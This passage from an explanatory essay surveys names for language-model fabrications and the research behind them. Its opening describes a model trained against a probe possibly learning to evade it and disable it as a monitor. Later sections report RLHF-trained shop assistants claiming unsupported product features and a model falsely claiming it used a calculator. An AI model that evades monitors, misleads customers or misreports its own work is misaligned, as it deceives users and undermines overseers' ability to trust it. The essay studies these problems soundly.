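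A model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to change its internal activity so that false claims no longer produce the usual signal, which would also make the probe useless as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Changes in the trained model's own activity therefore couldn't affect the score.

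The trained model could still learn wording that the frozen copy scored highly even when a correction was false, but the evidence suggests that this didn't happen much. As training continued, Gemini judged more of the corrections and retractions to be successful, which wouldn't happen if the model were only raising its probe scores without improving its corrections. Using the reward probes to select corrections also worked equally well when the probes read the trained model's activity instead of the frozen copy's.

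Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation might change the result. They attribute the result to honest corrections being easier to learn than evasion. That may not hold for associated errors, where the probe's signal is weak. If the probe rates a false but familiar-sounding correction as highly as a true one, the model could earn the reward without learning evasion.

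## Should fabricated answers be called hallucination, confabulation or bullshitting?

A hallucination probe learns to detect whatever researchers labelled as hallucinations in its training data, and they don't all use the same definition. Obeso and colleagues counted any detail that a web search didn't support, while Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods. Other writers reject the word "hallucination" and prefer "confabulation", "bullshitting" or "guessing". These terms suggest different accounts of what happens inside a model, and the findings on recognition, abstention and error signals fit some of them better than others.

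### Three meanings of "hallucination"

By about 2000, computer vision researchers were using "hallucination" for methods that deliberately add plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. In later work on machine translation and summarisation, the word came to mean a fault, namely text that the source document doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues used it this way in a 2020 study of automatic summaries. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cites that study and describes hallucinated content as "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists adopted the word for almost any false statement by a chatbot. As *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) points out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the term could give people a wrong idea of how the model works, but the company kept using it.

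A summary can be checked against its source, but an answer about Michael Batkin usually has no source text, so researchers need another standard for it. Some check whether the answer is true, and others check whether the model had the knowledge to give it. Lu and colleagues took the second approach when they counted every specific answer about an invented subject as a hallucination.

The choice of standard can change the count for a single answer. Suppose a user gives a model a short article about an obscure chemist and asks for a biography. The model makes five claims.

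| Claim | Where it came from | False | Not in the article | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1868 | A mistake in the article | Yes | No | No |
| The Sorbonne, where she studied, is in Paris | Training data | No | Yes | No |
| She never married | A mistake in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her birthday was 7 May | A guess that happens to be right | No | Yes | Yes |
| She died in 1931 | A wrong guess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
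| **Total** | | **3** | **4** | **2** |

The answer contains two, three or four hallucinations, depending on the definition, and only the date of death counts under all of them. The choice of definition also affects which remedies seem to work. Training the model to stick to the article would fix everything in the fourth column but leave the wrong birth year. A probe that detected missing knowledge perfectly would flag the two guesses, but researchers who graded it on falsehoods would find that it caught one out of three and wrongly flagged a true claim.

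### The medical terms

In medicine, a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a matching external stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. It can be a symptom of schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, and bereaved people often have hallucinations too. The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry give three reasons why the comparison with chatbots fails. First, there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Second, writing an answer is an action, while hallucination is a disturbance of perception. Third, scientists disagree about what hallucinations are, so the comparison explains one unclear thing by another.

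The last reason is the weakest, because researchers can define a borrowed word precisely, even if they have often failed to do so here. The other two are convincing if someone uses the word to explain an error. They matter less if the word is only a label, though Pantsar and Fabry reply that many users won't recognise the label as a metaphor.

Confabulation seems at first to fit better than hallucination. The journalist Benj Edwards proposed the term for chatbots in 2023 because people confabulate when they fill a gap in memory without meaning to deceive anyone. Doctors see it in dementia and in conditions such as Anton's syndrome, in which blind people deny that they are blind. Healthy people also confabulate, for instance when explaining their choices in psychology experiments. People who confabulate typically believe their story and may defend it against objections.

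Pantsar and Fabry object that the kind of confabulation Edwards describes involves seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and chatbots have no personal past. They add that confabulation often helps people make sense of themselves, and they see no evidence that it serves this purpose in chatbots.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid most of these objections by defining confabulation through behaviour. They use the word for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change for irrelevant reasons when somebody repeats the question. This differs from the medical meaning, which includes a patient who tells the same false story every morning. A model that kept giving the same wrong answer would not be confabulating under the behavioural definition.

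### Liars and bullshitters

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt published *On Bullshit* as an essay in 1986 and as a short book in 2005. He argues that liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. A liar hides that he is trying to lead us away from what he believes is true, while a bullshitter hides that he doesn't care whether his statements are true, an attitude Frankfurt calls "indifference to how things really are".

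Suppose somebody asks three people which sport Michael Batkin plays. Anna believes it is tennis but says chess to mislead, so she is lying. Ben has no idea but wants to seem well informed, so he says chess as if he knew. He is bullshitting, even if Batkin does play chess. Carla says she doesn't know but would guess chess, so she is neither lying nor bullshitting.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), philosophers at the University of Glasgow, apply the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and distinguish two kinds:

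- Hard bullshit comes with an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.
- Soft bullshit comes without that intention.

They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they reflect its design, which is to produce text that passes for human writing, and accuracy is only a by-product. The philosophers recognise that a rock doesn't care about truth either, but reply that a rock, unlike ChatGPT, doesn't produce text that looks like assertions.

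They are more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. Their argument draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. On this view, ChatGPT aims to seem like an ordinary conversation partner, which misleads users about what it is doing.

Hicks and colleagues consider even ChatGPT's true statements bullshit, because the model predicts the next token in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false. They therefore reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation", which imply that something unusual happens only when the model gets an answer wrong.

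### Can a system without concerns be indifferent?

Several critics reply that indifference requires an agent. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the original paper applies Frankfurt's concept to a system that isn't an agent. An article in Times Higher Education, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, says Frankfurt's project is a moral one and argues that the paper misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology. Pantsar and Fabry make the objection in more detail. They reject the label "soft bullshit" on the grounds that ChatGPT isn't "engaged" in anything and has no agenda. They also reject "hard bullshit", arguing that describing a system as if it had intentions doesn't give it any, and that its developers' intentions are a separate matter.

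The reply to the charge of hard bullshit is strong, because the definition requires an actual intention. The reply to the charge of soft bullshit is weaker, because that definition only rules out an intention to mislead people about an agenda, and a system without an agenda easily meets that condition. But the charge is then rather empty. Calling a bored student who makes up an answer "indifferent" is informative partly because the student could have cared about the truth. If the word only means that ChatGPT has no concerns, it doesn't help us decide which of its answers to trust.

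Wyatt's *Output first* develops a similar criticism from work by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), who argue that a model tuned for correctness seems to track the truth to some extent, so it can't be wholly indifferent to it. They also think a useful account of bullshit should cover some replies and not others. People naturally call it bullshit when ChatGPT lists five articles that don't exist, but not when Claude finds real flaws in a draft paper. On the view of Hicks and colleagues, both replies are bullshit.

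Wyatt's solution is to judge only the output. He counts an assertion as bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. He adapts this from an account by Florian Cova. In one of Cova's examples, a waiter in Nice describes sardines in oil as the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The name has some connection to the dish, but it doesn't help a tourist decide what to order.

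This account is selective and makes no assumptions about a model's mind, but it groups answers differently from Frankfurt's. A lucky guess at Batkin's sport wouldn't be bullshit, because it would help the person asking, but a well-founded answer that turned out to be wrong might be. The account may suit users who want to know whether an answer is any good, but it can't explain how the model came to give it.

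*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues instead that the indifference to truth lies in training. In its account, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings shape the model's replies, rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, but not truth as such. This is easier to test than a claim about what a model cares about, but it is too sweeping, since raters can prefer an answer because they recognise it as correct. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers rewards correctness directly. The right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise also rewards correctness, but it scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so it encourages guessing.

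### Shameless guesses

The blogger Scott Alexander prefers the word "guess" for this reason. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), he compares a language model to a pupil taking an exam. Most pupils will guess on a multiple-choice question, but few would answer an essay question they know nothing about by writing that Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin in 1910 and citing a historian called John Smith, because the tiny chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model, and over trillions of training examples even very unlikely guesses are sometimes right. Alexander therefore thinks it is less surprising that models make things up than that they sometimes don't, which he attributes to the later stages of training.

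The comparison works better for right-or-wrong grading than for pre-training. In pre-training, a model's score depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it put 90% on "Smith" after "my friend Mr.", it would usually score very badly, so confident wrong guesses are penalized. The best strategy is to spread the probability over many surnames according to how common they are. The model outputs a definite "Smith" only when the system picks one token from that spread.

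Alexander also claims, without giving a source, that features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates. The evidence from probes supports only the weaker claim that a model's activity often differs when it has little information about a subject. Alexander originally planned to call hallucinated answers lies, but rightly dropped the word because the model has no better answer to hide.

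### "Bullshitting" as a kind of unfaithful reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues use "bullshitting" more narrowly than Hicks and colleagues do. They apply it to an example in which Haiku claimed to have worked out a cosine with a calculator. They use "motivated reasoning" for the example in which Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer. Anthropic's summary for general readers links "bullshitting" to Frankfurt.

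In this usage, as in Frankfurt's, a reply can be bullshitting even if the final number is right. But the term applies only when Haiku's description of its work doesn't match its computation, so most of its true statements would not qualify. For example, the researchers called its steps in the square root problem faithful.

Frankfurt's distinction might not separate the two cosine examples the way the researchers' labels do. The invented calculator fits his idea that a bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing. The motivated reasoning arguably fits too, since the user's suggestion determined the value and Haiku presented it as the result of a calculation. The researchers' labels are useful because they separate two computations, but they don't test Frankfurt's theory.

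### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure indifference to truth. They accept that a model may not have beliefs in the human sense, and work instead with an "effective belief". This is the probability *p* that the model gives to a statement when they ask about it in a multiple-choice question. They compare it with what the model claims in its reply, where *y* is 1 if it claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

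BI = 1 − |*r*|

*r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/*σ* · √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *μ*₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, *μ*₀ is the same average for those it claims are false, *σ* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. *r* is an ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims.

Suppose a sales assistant answers questions about eight televisions. It gives each of four televisions a 0.9 probability of having a certain feature and each of the other four a 0.1 probability, so *σ* is 0.4.

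| The assistant claims the feature for | *μ*₁ | *μ*₀ | *r* | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four it believes have it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The four it believes lack it | 0.10 | 0.90 | −1.00 | 0 |
| The four it believes have it and two others | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Two from each group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the third row, *q* is 6/8, so *r* = (0.533/0.4) × √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.58. An honest assistant and a consistent liar both score 0 but differ in the sign of *r*. Both should score 0 if the index follows Frankfurt, because the liar's claims also depend on its beliefs.

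Liang and colleagues also sort misleading language into four forms:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, as in "studies suggest" that a product "may help".
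- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

Only unverified claims overlap much with fabrication. A model can palter without making anything up.

### The effect of training on human feedback

In the main experiment, a model acted as a shop's assistant and had product information that the customer couldn't see. The researchers varied the information about the cheapest product, so that the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or not specified. They tested Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

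| Information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the original model expressed uncertainty 62% of the time and the trained one 10%. Llama 2 7B changed similarly. In one example, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen, but the product information doesn't specify the screen type for two of the three televisions. The original Llama 2 replied that the type was not specified. After RLHF, it replied that those two could offer "deeper blacks" and "more vibrant colors", which suggests OLED screens without claiming that the televisions have them.

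The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The researchers also report that the training changed the models' claims more than their multiple-choice answers, and conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. All four forms of misleading language became more common in the shop, with increases of 27–58%. The increases were only about 8–10% on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios they wrote for 100 kinds of assistant, and 4–10% on political questions. Prompts alone also increased unverified claims, by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when assistants were asked to serve both the user and a company with conflicting interests.

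These results are good evidence that rewarding immediate satisfaction can teach a model to make unsupported claims, but weaker evidence about RLHF in general. In the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, training Tülu 3 on human preferences improved abstention in most scenarios. The effect of such training probably depends on whether raters can tell that an answer is unsupported and whether they mark it down.

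The index has several weaknesses. It is undefined for an assistant that claims the feature for all eight televisions, because *μ*₀ then has no value, even though this would be the clearest case of a salesman who ignores the facts. The formula also has no value of *y* for "I don't know", although the loss of such replies was one of the largest changes in the experiment. A model with no information might give every statement a probability near 0.5. Its beliefs would then barely differ between statements, so its index could be high because of ignorance rather than indifference.

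The researchers measure belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question, not by reading its internal activity, and the question's format can affect the answer. On BullshitEval, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o scored 0.95 and 0.99, so close to the maximum that the researchers warn of a ceiling effect. They also restricted this test to scenarios with negative information. If that made the models' beliefs uniformly low, it alone would make the correlation small.

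The four forms are hard to identify reliably. A language model's labels matched the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, but the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.03–0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their majority view is therefore a poor standard for judging the labels, although the model matched it every time when at least 80% of the raters agreed.

### Comparing the words with what happens inside

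Each word can be turned into an expectation about a model's internal activity, even if the people who use it don't intend one.

| Word | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false answer that looks like a real memory from the inside |
| Confabulation | A gap in recall that the model fills without registering it |
| Bullshitting | Replies that don't depend on what the model knows |
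| Lying | The correct answer, and a process that avoids giving it |
| Guessing | Little information, some sign of this, and answers that depend on the penalty for errors |

"Hallucination" fits the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because the model's internal states during these errors closely resembled those during correct recall. The word is a poor fit for invented answers about obscure subjects, because probes of the model's internal states usually detected them.

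The idea of filling a gap matches what Tuomi found in Phi-2, which credited a made-up inventor with an electric motor although it recalled no facts about him. However, the models that researchers have examined most closely do detect many such gaps, and both Gemma 2 and Haiku have features that respond to unfamiliar names. Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy may be closer to confabulation in the medical sense, because his familiar name seems to have suppressed the features that would have led Haiku to abstain.

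The broad claim by Hicks and colleagues, that the process is the same for true and false sentences, fits the evidence worst. It holds only if we ignore what happens between the prompt and the prediction. Haiku predicts the next token in both cases, but it gets "Basketball" from features specific to Michael Jordan and has no such features for Batkin. Whether it answers at all also depends partly on a rough sign of whether it knows the answer.

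The evidence better supports a weaker form of the claim, that models sometimes fail to use available information in their replies. Wagner found that models challenged sound and false premises alike, even though their internal activity was a moderately reliable guide to which were false. Orgad and colleagues were able to use a model's internal activity to pick out correct answers that it rarely gave. This failure resembles indifference, but it could also mean that training never connected the internal signal to the reply.

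Telling a model to bullshit is another way to look for a distinct process. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared instructions to tell the truth, lie or bullshit in Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen models. The models generally wrote less reasoning when telling the truth than when lying or bullshitting. If bullshitting only meant skipping the effort of finding the truth, we might have expected it to involve less reasoning than telling the truth. But the three models interpreted the instruction to bullshit differently, and following such an instruction may have little in common with making up a birthday without being told to.

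"Lying" would require more than an error on a question the model can answer. Simhi and colleagues found many such errors, but a slightly different prompt was enough to produce them, and the experiment did not show that the model was avoiding the correct answer.

"Guessing" fits best when the model has little information. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstained far less often when researchers told it that only correct answers would count. The word doesn't fit the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues describe.

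Pantsar and Fabry would drop the metaphors and call these answers "wrong" or "inaccurate". These words are sensible for describing an output, but they don't distinguish a copied mistake from an invented date, and they leave out lucky guesses. "Fabrication" separates these cases without implying that the model perceives, remembers or cares about anything. But it does imply that the model lacked the information, which nobody can tell from the answer alone.
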